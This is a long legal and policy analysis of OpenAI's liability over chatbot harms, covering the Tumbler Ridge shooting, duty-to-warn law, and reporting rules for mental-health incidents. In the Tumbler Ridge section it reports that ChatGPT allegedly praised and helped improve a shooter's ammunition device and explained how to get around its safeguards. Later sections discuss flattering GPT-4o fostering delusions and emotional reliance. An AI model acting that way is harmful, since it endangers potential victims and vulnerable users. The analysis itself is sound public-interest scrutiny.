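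The internal warnings matter to the deception claim because OpenAI kept publicly giving assurances of safety after the warnings gave it reason to doubt them. To win on this claim, the states do not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular child's death. Much of this approach comes from the suits against Meta.

There is less evidence that OpenAI knew of harm to its users than there was against Meta. Bernard and Hendrix describe whistleblowers, other insiders and OpenAI's own public admissions, but not internal studies of users' distress. No survey like Instagram's or sworn answer like Zuckerberg's has surfaced yet. The states are roughly where Meta's opponents would have been without Frances Haugen's documents.

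OpenAI publicly pledged a share of its computing power to safety research, and the states allege that it did not keep the promise. The Raines make a related charge and put the share at 20 percent. They quote Jan Leike, who helped lead the team the pledge was meant to benefit, as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had struggled to get enough computing power. This is quite good evidence of a broken promise, because the pledge included a number. But Leike's team worked on preventing AI systems from causing catastrophe for humanity, not on how ChatGPT talks to lonely teenagers, so the evidence shows little about what OpenAI knew of suicide or delusions. Few parents can have relied on the pledge when they let a child use ChatGPT.

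The Raines quote other insiders who complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week. This criticism is more relevant because Adam used GPT-4o. But the staff who called the testing "squeezed" belonged to a team that also assessed catastrophic risks. Rushed tests for one danger suggest that OpenAI may have rushed tests for others, but they don't show what longer testing would have found.

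Florida's choice of the page for parents looks more promising, because OpenAI makes specific statements there about a specific feature and can measure how often that feature fails. If OpenAI's records showed that alerts regularly arrived hours late while it was telling parents they could depend on them, the states would have the same kind of evidence they used against Instagram's Take a Break. They would need the delivery logs, the date somebody at OpenAI read them, and the wording of the page on that date.

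## The Tumbler Ridge account: when staff know of one dangerous user

In June 2025, OpenAI employees read some of Jesse Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The company banned her account but did not call the police. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Because employees had read those conversations, OpenAI had actual knowledge of what she wrote in them, unlike in the Raine case, where software allegedly flagged hundreds of messages and apparently nobody read them. The dispute is about what the employees concluded and whether the company owed anything to the people she later shot.

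### From the flag to the apology

In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence dated February 26, 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system detected the account and that reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, they decided that she had broken the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning" that would justify a referral. OpenAI shut the account down.

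After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it missed her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. It then passed the account to the police. The ban had let Van Rootselaar know that OpenAI had noticed her, but the company had not told anyone who could have gone to see her.

According to the police, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

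By February 20 the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's staff knew of the account. *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026), Decoder.ca's short summary of the story, says that roughly a dozen employees discussed what she had written and that some urged the company to notify the authorities. OpenAI at first defended its decision. It said the account had not shown a credible risk of serious harm to others, and it warned of "over-enforcement", according to MobileSyrup (2026). Canadian ministers met the company's representatives on February 24, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

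Sam Altman apologised in a letter to the town on April 24, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as quoted in Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. The apology confirms that OpenAI made no report in June 2025, but it is not an admission that the law required one or that the reviewers misapplied their rules.

### Who decided not to call

Seven families sued in April, and on September 2 another thirty plaintiffs, including pupils, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). If that is true, the team's conclusion was the opposite of the one in O'Leary's letter.

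*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes one of the September complaints alleging that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, "or someone in his chain of command" overruled the team, and that Altman ratified the decision. The plaintiffs make this allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it. Lehane's department handles public relations and politics, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI was protecting its reputation.

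Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. The investigators and the legal department both report to Kwon. He also denied that politics or public relations played any role. His statements to reporters leave open whether the investigators recommended a referral and who turned it down.

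British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on September 21 and blames him and other leaders. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The complaint may therefore repeat what the newspaper had already heard rather than provide a second source for the story.

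A disagreement among a dozen employees doesn't show that the cautious side was wrong, since any serious review of hard cases will produce some disagreement. It would be worse for OpenAI if the people trained to assess threats agreed with one another and someone without that training overruled them. A written recommendation from June 2025, and the reply to it, would resolve most of the uncertainty about what happened. Who made the decision matters mainly for punitive damages, which in California require misconduct by someone senior. For ordinary negligence, what the investigators knew probably counts as the company's knowledge.

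### The threshold and how it moved

OpenAI has described its test for calling the police in several ways.

| When | The test |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" |
| August 2025 | "An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" |
| February 2026 | An imminent and credible risk, even if the user has not discussed a target, means and timing |

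TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes the August wording, in which OpenAI said only that it *may* refer such a case. By April 2026 the company was saying that it does notify the police.

The reviewers may well have applied the 2025 test correctly, since an attack eight months after the ban is hard to call imminent. If so, the test was a poor one for this kind of danger. A 2018 FBI study of active shooters found that about three quarters of those whose planning time investigators could establish had planned for a week or longer. A company that waits for a message showing that an attack is close may never see one, because the user may not write it or may write it in an account the company hasn't found.

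O'Leary wrote that under the newer criteria OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account "if it were discovered today". She added that the company had begun refining those criteria with outside experts "several months ago". She was writing in late February, so that work began before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

If OpenAI relaxed the test in, say, November, it then had about three months in which its own rules called for a referral, and it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence. Nothing in the letter suggests that it did. The date of the change could also affect the trial, because Rule 407 excludes evidence only of precautions taken after the injury.

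OpenAI disclosed on October 30 that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country or outcome. Without those, it is clear that OpenAI is using its policy but not whether it is referring the right people. It would help to know how many referrals the police found groundless, and how often OpenAI overruled investigators who recommended one. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing either figure.

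Other companies have disclosed less about their rules. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, one involving an alleged threat to its chief executive, without having published a threshold for such reports.

### The rule against a duty to rescue

In American law, even certain knowledge that someone is in danger generally creates no duty to help. A person with a rope who sees a stranger drowning need not throw it, and a person who learns that one stranger plans to attack another need not warn anyone. Courts make exceptions if the defendant helped to create the danger, took on the job of protecting people and did it carelessly, or has a special relationship with the victim or the dangerous person.

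The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at the university's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational. The head of psychiatry then ordered his staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her that October.

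In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps, depending on the case.

Courts and legislators later narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a youth who had threatened to kill a young child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed one. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. In 1985 California's legislature limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicated a serious threat against "a reasonably identifiable victim or victims". A therapist can meet the duty by making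 reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Some other states permit therapists to warn but do not require it.

### Whether it should reach a chatbot company

The comparison with a therapist is closer than it first looks. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell few others. OpenAI employs staff to assess whether users are dangerous and consults mental health experts on difficult cases. Once its staff have read a threat and believed it, a telephone call takes the company very little effort, and the potential victims usually have no other way of learning of the danger.

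But a therapist has met the patient, usually more than once, and can ask another question, while a reviewer has only a transcript, which may be fiction, a joke or passing anger. There are no settled professional standards for predicting violence from chat logs, so a jury asked what a competent reviewer "should have" concluded would have little basis for deciding except the shooting itself. A duty that began when an employee read a threat would also give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

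Courts could answer that last objection with constructive knowledge. The lack of standards is harder to answer, but it matters least when the company's own specialists concluded at the time that a threat was credible, because a jury then doesn't have to guess what they should have concluded. A narrow duty to report threats that trained staff have judged credible would cover Tumbler Ridge if the plaintiffs are right about the June recommendation, but probably wouldn't if O'Leary's account is complete.

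Even then, California's requirement of an identifiable victim might be an obstacle. "Real people" could mean named classmates or people in general, and a threat against one school is somewhere between the two.

The plaintiffs can also argue that OpenAI contributed to the danger rather than merely failing to prevent it. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a defendant who did not contribute to a danger has no duty to protect others from it without a special relationship, even if the harm was foreseeable. That rule doesn't cover a defendant who did contribute. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, contrasts ChatGPT with a Google search about guns: "This is technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders." The April complaints accuse OpenAI of aiding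 and abetting the shooting.

The magazine Mother Jones, relying partly on unnamed sources, has reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made as "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards. If the logs confirm this, the rule against a duty to rescue would protect OpenAI much less, because its product would have helped her prepare. The plaintiffs would still have to show that the help made a difference.

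They would also have to show that a call to the police would have prevented the harm. Police in Tumbler Ridge might have taken any guns from the house, or they might have spoken to a polite teenager and left, much as the campus police did with Poddar.

A court may apply the law of British Columbia instead of California, in which case *Tarasoff* would be only a foreign precedent. The nearest Canadian authority is *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist examined an accused man for his defence lawyer and believed that he would kill prostitutes in Vancouver. Canada's Supreme Court held that public safety can override even a lawyer's duty of secrecy if there is a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. The ruling allows a warning but does not require one. Because it covers threats to a group, it would help in a case about a school.

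### The case against calling more often

Two hundred referrals a quarter from roughly 1.2 billion users is about one user in six million. If OpenAI lowered its threshold until it referred one user in 100,000, the police would receive 12,000 referrals a quarter, or about 130 a day. If 50 of those people were going to attack somebody, which is an invented and probably generous number, officers would visit 239 harmless people for each dangerous one.

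Some of those police visits would do harm. By the Washington Post's count, about one in five people whom American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness, and someone who types violent fantasies to a chatbot is more likely than most to be mentally unwell. OpenAI said in August 2025 that, to respect users' privacy, it would not refer them to the police if they threatened only themselves.

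OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, according to a news report that the company linked to as evidence of success. The FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. OpenAI may have saved the boy's life. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. That complaint is reasonable, because the replies could show whether he was making plans or following along with a story, and anyone deciding whether to lock him up should have had them.

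Users who expect a call to the police may also stop confiding. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would avoid treatment or withhold information from their therapists, and that violence would increase as a result. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards tested this by comparing American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 percent. The estimate seems too large to take at face value, because few killers are in therapy and other things changed in those states over the same years, but it is some evidence that the worry is real. If a potential attacker stops talking to ChatGPT, he loses any calming effect it might have had, and OpenAI loses its chance to spot the danger.

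Other users lose some privacy because OpenAI can't find the few dangerous ones without screening everyone. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, saying the company misled them about how private their conversations are, according to Law360. OpenAI thus faced one set of plaintiffs who say its people read too much and another who say its people read a threat and didn't report it. These complaints don't strictly contradict each other, because a user could accept a small safety team opening a chat after a serious warning and still object to contractors at other companies reading it without consent. OpenAI could address part of both complaints by telling users plainly who may read their chats and what would make the company call the police.

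These are good arguments against reporting based on software flags or one alarming message, but they are a weaker defence of the decision in June 2025. By then OpenAI's staff had read the chats, so any loss of privacy from reading them had already happened. The company had also judged the user dangerous enough to ban. One more referral would have added little work for anyone.

OpenAI can also take steps short of calling the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). It also plans to have ChatGPT end chats in which a user is fixated on hurting someone, and it may pause the accounts of people who keep returning to the subject. Ending a chat is easy and private, but like the ban in June 2025, it alerts nobody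 except the user.

### The lawsuits and the sealed chats

OpenAI asked the federal court in September to dismiss the victims' lawsuits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company said the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. This suggests that OpenAI may want to share the blame with others in those areas. Its practical argument is sound for the shooting itself, because those witnesses and records are in the province. But OpenAI decided not to call the police, and the people and messages that could explain that decision are presumably in California.

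British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, though OpenAI prefers the province's courts. Premier David Eby blamed the September lawsuits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, which he called inexcusable, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province wants damages for costs including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, which could affect far more people than the damages would.

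OpenAI and Altman also tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled against them on December 3, 2026. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered the release of most of the logs on December 8. As the plaintiffs had asked, she held back conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives and other weapons. She gave the two sides 14 days to meet about how to file those under seal.

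OpenAI had offered several reasons for secrecy, and Corley found none of them compelling. It cited the RCMP's investigation and the province's privacy law, but neither the police nor the provincial government had asked her to seal anything, and the province opposed sealing. OpenAI also cited the Stored Communications Act, a U.S. law that limits when companies may disclose users' electronic communications. Corley wrote that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Even where it does apply, the Act lets a company give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, so it would have been a poor excuse for not alerting them in June 2025.

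She refused the plaintiffs one redaction, of possible sexual content involving a minor, because she considered how ChatGPT responded to a person who said she was a minor with mental health problems to be a central issue. This matters for OpenAI because a reviewer who saw those statements would have been looking at a troubled child as well as a possible attacker, and a child usually has parents or a school the company could tell. The order does not decide whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. The logs should show what reviewers could have read, but they can't show which parts the reviewers opened or what they told their managers.

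British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating separately and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Canada's bill

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and would provide for crisis protocols when a user's chats point to suicide, self-harm or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

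A protocol for violence could mean showing a helpline, alerting a parent or calling the police, and those choices have very different consequences. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded a Canadian group on AI safety, said the bill's effectiveness will depend on the details. In Tumbler Ridge, it would have mattered whether a company must report a threat that is credible but not imminent, and whether a manager may overrule the staff who assessed it. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the companies' safety systems are examined only by "the same people who make money from it". A rule requiring the company to record each declined referral, with the reasons and the name of whoever declined it, would let a regulator review those decisions without increasing police call-outs.

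## Reporting rules for chatbots and proposals modelled on drug safety

Suppose that a company with 100 million weekly users releases a new model. A month later, its dashboard shows that the share of users with signs of emotional reliance has doubled from 0.15 to 0.3 percent, an increase of 150,000 people. Employees have seen the number, so the company has actual knowledge of it. Yet none of the main AI reporting rules in California, New York or the European Union would require the company to tell anyone, because those rules cover only suicide, serious injuries to particular people, and catastrophes.

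### What California will count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes closest to collecting figures on distress. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. The law probably covers ChatGPT, because people use it for much more than those purposes. But *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites analysts who think the exemptions could exclude mainstream chatbots.

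Companies must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also send an annual report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the company's protocols. It may include "only the information listed", so a company could not add its figures on emotional reliance, though it could publish them elsewhere.

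The number of referrals will be a poor guide to how many people are in distress. A company whose classifier misses half of its suicidal users will report fewer referrals than a more careful competitor, and may look safer. The law also counts referrals rather than people. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and if each of those messages counted as a referral, he alone would account for more than 100. A million referrals could come from a million people who were each in distress once, or from 10,000 people in constant danger who were each referred 100 times.

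An earlier draft would have produced better figures. According to a California Legislature analysis, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The second count would have been especially useful because it measures what the product did. The draft also required regular audits by an independent third party. Lawmakers dropped both counts and the audits. JCOTS reports that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after changes the industry had requested.

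The final law still requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", although they no longer have to report the results. Those measurements may become public anyway, because anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation and demand the records in discovery.

### New York and the frontier laws

New York's AI companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It covers AI systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personal conversations. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.Law, the operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must refer users who show signs of them to a crisis service. The law requires notices to users but no reports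 to the state, so the attorney general, who enforces it, might not learn for years how many of a compliant company's users were at risk.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a handful of developers to report very different incidents, namely catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). California gives developers 15 days to report, and New York will give them 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027.

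Neither law fits harm that happens to one person at a time. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident. If a model contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes, the deaths would exceed that number but would be hard to call a single incident.

### Europe's serious incidents

The European Union's AI Act has a broader duty to report serious incidents, which Mengesha and colleagues divide into two parts. Companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems must report them to national authorities. Companies that make general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report them to the EU's AI Office. The high-risk category mostly covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the duty on model makers matters more for a chatbot like ChatGPT.

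The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to a person's health. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models specifies that this includes mental health. Companies that sign the code promise to report such harm within 15 days, or a death within 10, once they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved. A user's psychotic breakdown could therefore qualify. The doubling on the dashboard would not, because the company has not linked it to serious harm to anyone's health. Mengesha and colleagues object that the definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

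The Act and the code also require companies to monitor their high-risk systems and most capable models after release. Neither specifies how companies should analyse the data, so a company might satisfy this duty without measuring emotional reliance. A company that did measure it would have to decide for itself whether a doubling was important. No authority has to combine or publish the incident reports, which makes it less likely that anyone will notice twelve similar cases reported by different companies.

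### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

A government can also order companies to answer questions. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. According to JCOTS, the FTC wanted to know what they had done to evaluate the safety of chatbots acting as companions, limit their effects on children and teenagers, and inform users and parents of the risks. Anthropic, Microsoft and the maker of Replika were not among the recipients.

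These orders could reveal the kind of internal measurement that the state laws miss. But they do not create a standing duty to report, so the FTC would have to ask again to learn about a doubling in late 2026. JCOTS described the inquiry in August 2026 without mentioning any findings. The FTC's earlier study of social media and video companies took nearly four years, from orders in December 2020 to a report in September 2024, while ChatGPT's default model changed several times in 2025.

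### The 2026 bills

By August 2026, 16 chatbot laws, including New York's and California's, were in force or awaiting their start dates (Gluck and Fryc, 2026, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*). Several states based their laws on SB 243. JCOTS lists annual reports on safety measures and adverse incidents among the usual provisions. JCOTS also summarises four proposals in Congress, none of which would require companies to report harm. One, the SAFE BOTs Act, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health and bar states from regulating the same matters.

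The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), which lawmakers sent for study instead of passing, would go further. It would require companies with at least 500,000 monthly users to identify people who were becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot and take reasonable steps to reduce the dependence. A company could then not avoid the problem by not measuring it. The bill defines emotional dependence as relying on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. One sign might be distress at the thought of losing access.

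The company would not have to report the dependence, however. It would report to the attorney general only if a user died, attempted suicide or suffered certain other serious harms as a result of the chatbot. It would have 15 days after learning of the incident to file the report, and 60 more days to correct or add to it. The reports would be confidential, but the attorney general could publish totals. A rival bill in Virginia's House, HB 635, would have required companies to publish quarterly figures, the findings of their safety tests and an anonymised catalogue of incidents.

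Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported on September 10 that California Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. Another bill from that session, SB 1119, passed the Assembly on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). An earlier draft of SB 1119 required an independent child-safety audit every year. The auditor's report would go to the attorney general, who could share it in confidence with qualified researchers, according to a California Legislature analysis. The draft's list of harms included severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", according to a California Assembly analysis. An auditor under those terms might well ask about a doubling in teenagers' emotional reliance. The Assembly amended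 the bill twice in August, however, so the terms may have changed.

Many of these bills focus on minors, partly because a White House order discouraging state AI laws makes an exception for child safety. But the reports of harm sent to the Human Line Project mostly concern adults. Morrin and colleagues found a median age of 35, and only 13 of the 185 reports involved someone under 18. The reports are voluntary, so teenagers may be underrepresented. Still, a law that protected only minors would not have covered Allan Brooks, who is an adult.

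| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Would the doubling require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbot companies to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly referral counts and protocols, from July 2027 | No |
| New York's companion law | Nobody | Nothing | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Makers of the most capable models to the AI Office | Serious incidents, including serious harm to health | No |
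| SB 53 and RAISE | Large frontier developers to the state | Catastrophic harms, security breaches, loss of control | No |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Seven named companies to the FTC | Answers to a set of questions | Not unless the FTC asks again |
| Virginia's SB 796 (not passed) | Companies with 500,000 or more monthly users to the attorney general | Deaths, suicide attempts and other serious harms, within 15 days | No, but the company would have to try to reduce the dependence |

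Suppose one of the newly reliant users attempts suicide, and her sister writes to the company blaming the chatbot. In Europe, the company might have to report the attempt within 15 days. Virginia's bill would also have required a report if the attempt arose from her use of the chatbot. California's annual count would include her only if the chatbot had referred her to a crisis service. A drug company would have to report serious individual cases and also look for patterns across all its data. The chatbot rules require some reporting of individual cases but hardly any searching for patterns.

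### A Yellow Card for chatbots

British doctors and patients use the Yellow Card scheme to report suspected side effects to the country's medicines regulator, the MHRA. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, suggest adapting it to cover mental health harms involving AI. They argue that doctors currently see the patients but not how the model works, companies have the conversations but lack clinical training, and regulators have legal powers but no information to act on.

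Under their proposal, a doctor who sees a patient with new psychosis, mania or a marked change in behaviour would ask about chatbots as routinely as about drugs and alcohol. The questions would include which system the patient uses, for how long and how late at night, whether the patient believes it is conscious, and what happens when they stop using it. A suspicion that the chatbot was involved would be enough for a report. Researchers and the company would then look for the cause and fix the model, and a regulator would check that they had. Companies would also have to give users and their families a way to report harm.

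The scheme's main difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. People use "AI psychosis" for mania, intense dependence and ordinary chatbot mistakes, so Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with experience of the problem to agree on a definition. When pairs of raters with clinical experience judged whether each of the Human Line Project's reports described delusions, they agreed 71 percent of the time, which is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

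The reporting form also needs careful design, because leaving out a question can skew the evidence about who is at risk. About a third of the 185 reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but that figure is probably too low because the form for people writing about someone else did not ask about earlier diagnoses. Nine percent of those people mentioned one, compared with 55 percent of people writing about themselves.

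A doctor's report would be much more useful if it identified the model version, but few patients will know it. The form could ask for the dates of the worst conversations and, if the patient agreed, the account name. The company could then look up the version in its records.

The MHRA already takes reports about software and AI in healthcare. But ChatGPT is not sold as a medical device, so the regulator would probably need new powers to make OpenAI act on a report.

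JCOTS would put the duty to report on the companies instead. They would send Virginia's mental health and public health departments details of adverse incidents, including crisis referrals and cases where the chatbot responded badly to a crisis. They would also file a risk assessment and an annual report on users' complaints. Local mental health services would collect their own data on crises associated with digital products, which the state could compare with the companies' reports. The attorney general would investigate suspected violations. This seems more practical than relying only on doctors, who are busy and may not think to ask about chatbots.

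### Sharing the borderline cases

Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised data on adverse events with independent researchers and public health authorities through secure repositories. The data would include borderline cases, where worrying patterns of use have not led to any reported harm. Companies would also publish the results of their safety experiments, whatever the outcome.

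This proposal is meant to bring out information like the dashboard figure. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses, which are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. If a company shared only confirmed injuries, researchers would have to wait for people to get hurt, and would then have too few cases to learn much from. If it also shared borderline cases, they could check whether users who become dependent on a chatbot later develop delusions, and which patterns come first.

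The software that would find these cases is the weak point. Moore and colleagues' program agreed with human readers moderately well overall, but hardly better than chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. It also had trouble telling roleplay from sincere statements. The researchers recommend using it only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check. If a company shared millions of flags without checking them, most would be classifier errors.

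The proposal is voluntary, and a company with worrying figures has the most reason to decline. Privacy is also a problem, but researchers often wouldn't need the conversations themselves. They could investigate the doubling with a record of the month, the model version, the sign detected, the hours of use and whether the sign was still present four weeks later.

### Sorting harms by their trend

Mengesha and colleagues' proposal requires no new reports. Analysts would use whatever journalists, companies and others have already published. They would first define who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event counts as harm, and what period the analysis covers. They would then estimate the trends in exposure and in harm per unit of exposure.

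In the dashboard example, suppose the company's users also grew from 100 million to 110 million. The number of reliant users would rise from 150,000 to 330,000. Exposure would be up 10 percent and the rate of harm would have doubled, so analysts would label the trend "escalating" and the cause would need urgent investigation. If the number of users had fallen while the rate doubled, the trend would be "concentrating", and the remaining users would need targeted protection. The trend is "mitigating" if exposure grows but the rate of harm does not, and "receding" if neither grows. Analysts who can't estimate the trends reliably are supposed to say so and leave the harm unclassified.

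That last option matters a great deal when the data come from the news. Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. A public database of AI incidents contained two cases from 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 from 2025. Most of the increase seems to come from three broad accounts, including a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A company that publishes its figures can therefore appear thousands of times more dangerous than one that doesn't.

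The method works much better with a company's own data. If the same classifier produced both figures, it probably made similar mistakes both times, and these would largely cancel out. A doubling could then still be meaningful even if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. Mengesha and colleagues' calculation treats the errors as independent, so in this case it would exaggerate the uncertainty. A classification of "escalating" is a reason to investigate, but nobody has a duty to do so.

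### A product that keeps changing

All these proposals borrow from drug safety, but critics can point to several differences between chatbots and medicines. One is that a chatbot, unlike a tablet, may change several times in six months. By the time twenty doctors have reported a problem, the version that caused it may have been replaced.

Most of the dated harms in the Human Line Project's reports began in or after April 2025, when OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations that month. The reports can't show whether the flattery, the memory or the growing number of users was responsible.

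A company can separate these causes with A/B tests, which are easier to run on a chatbot than on a drug. With a million users in each group, a real doubling of reliance would be far larger than chance could explain, and the company could test memory the same way. Frequent changes make case reports harder to interpret, but they also give the company repeated chances to find the cause.

Slow harms are harder to detect. The median user in the 185 reports had been using a chatbot for a year, and a two-week test can't show what happens over that time. A company could keep a small random group on an old version for longer, but only while it had no good reason to think either version was harming people. Regulators do monitor some medicines that change. Manufacturers update the flu vaccine nearly every year, and health authorities check each season's version for side effects.

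### Who holds the evidence

Most reports of drug side effects reach the FDA through manufacturers, which have a conflict of interest. The law therefore requires them to report suspicions, keep records and open those records to inspectors. This weakens the objection that chatbot companies would be reporting on themselves. However, reports of side effects usually start with a doctor or patient, who has no reason to protect the drug, while chatbot companies hold most of the evidence of harm.

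The larger problem is volume. If every flag counted as a report, explicit signs of suicidal planning alone would produce 1.2 million reports a week by OpenAI's estimate, and no regulator could read them all. Following the drug companies' example, a chatbot company could report each death or hospital admission individually and submit its prevalence estimates every quarter.

The reporting system would also need a rule for sudden changes. A regulator could require a report within 15 days if a randomised comparison showed that a new version had raised the rate of a serious sign by, say, a quarter. The report would have to include the classifier's questions and error rates, since a change in either could produce the rise. This rule would cover the doubling, but it would also give companies a reason not to run the comparison, so the regulator would have to require that too.

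### People who were already unwell

Many people who confide in a chatbot were lonely or depressed before they started using it. Au Yeung and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the chatbot may have supplied the subject of a delusion rather than caused it. Nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without harm.

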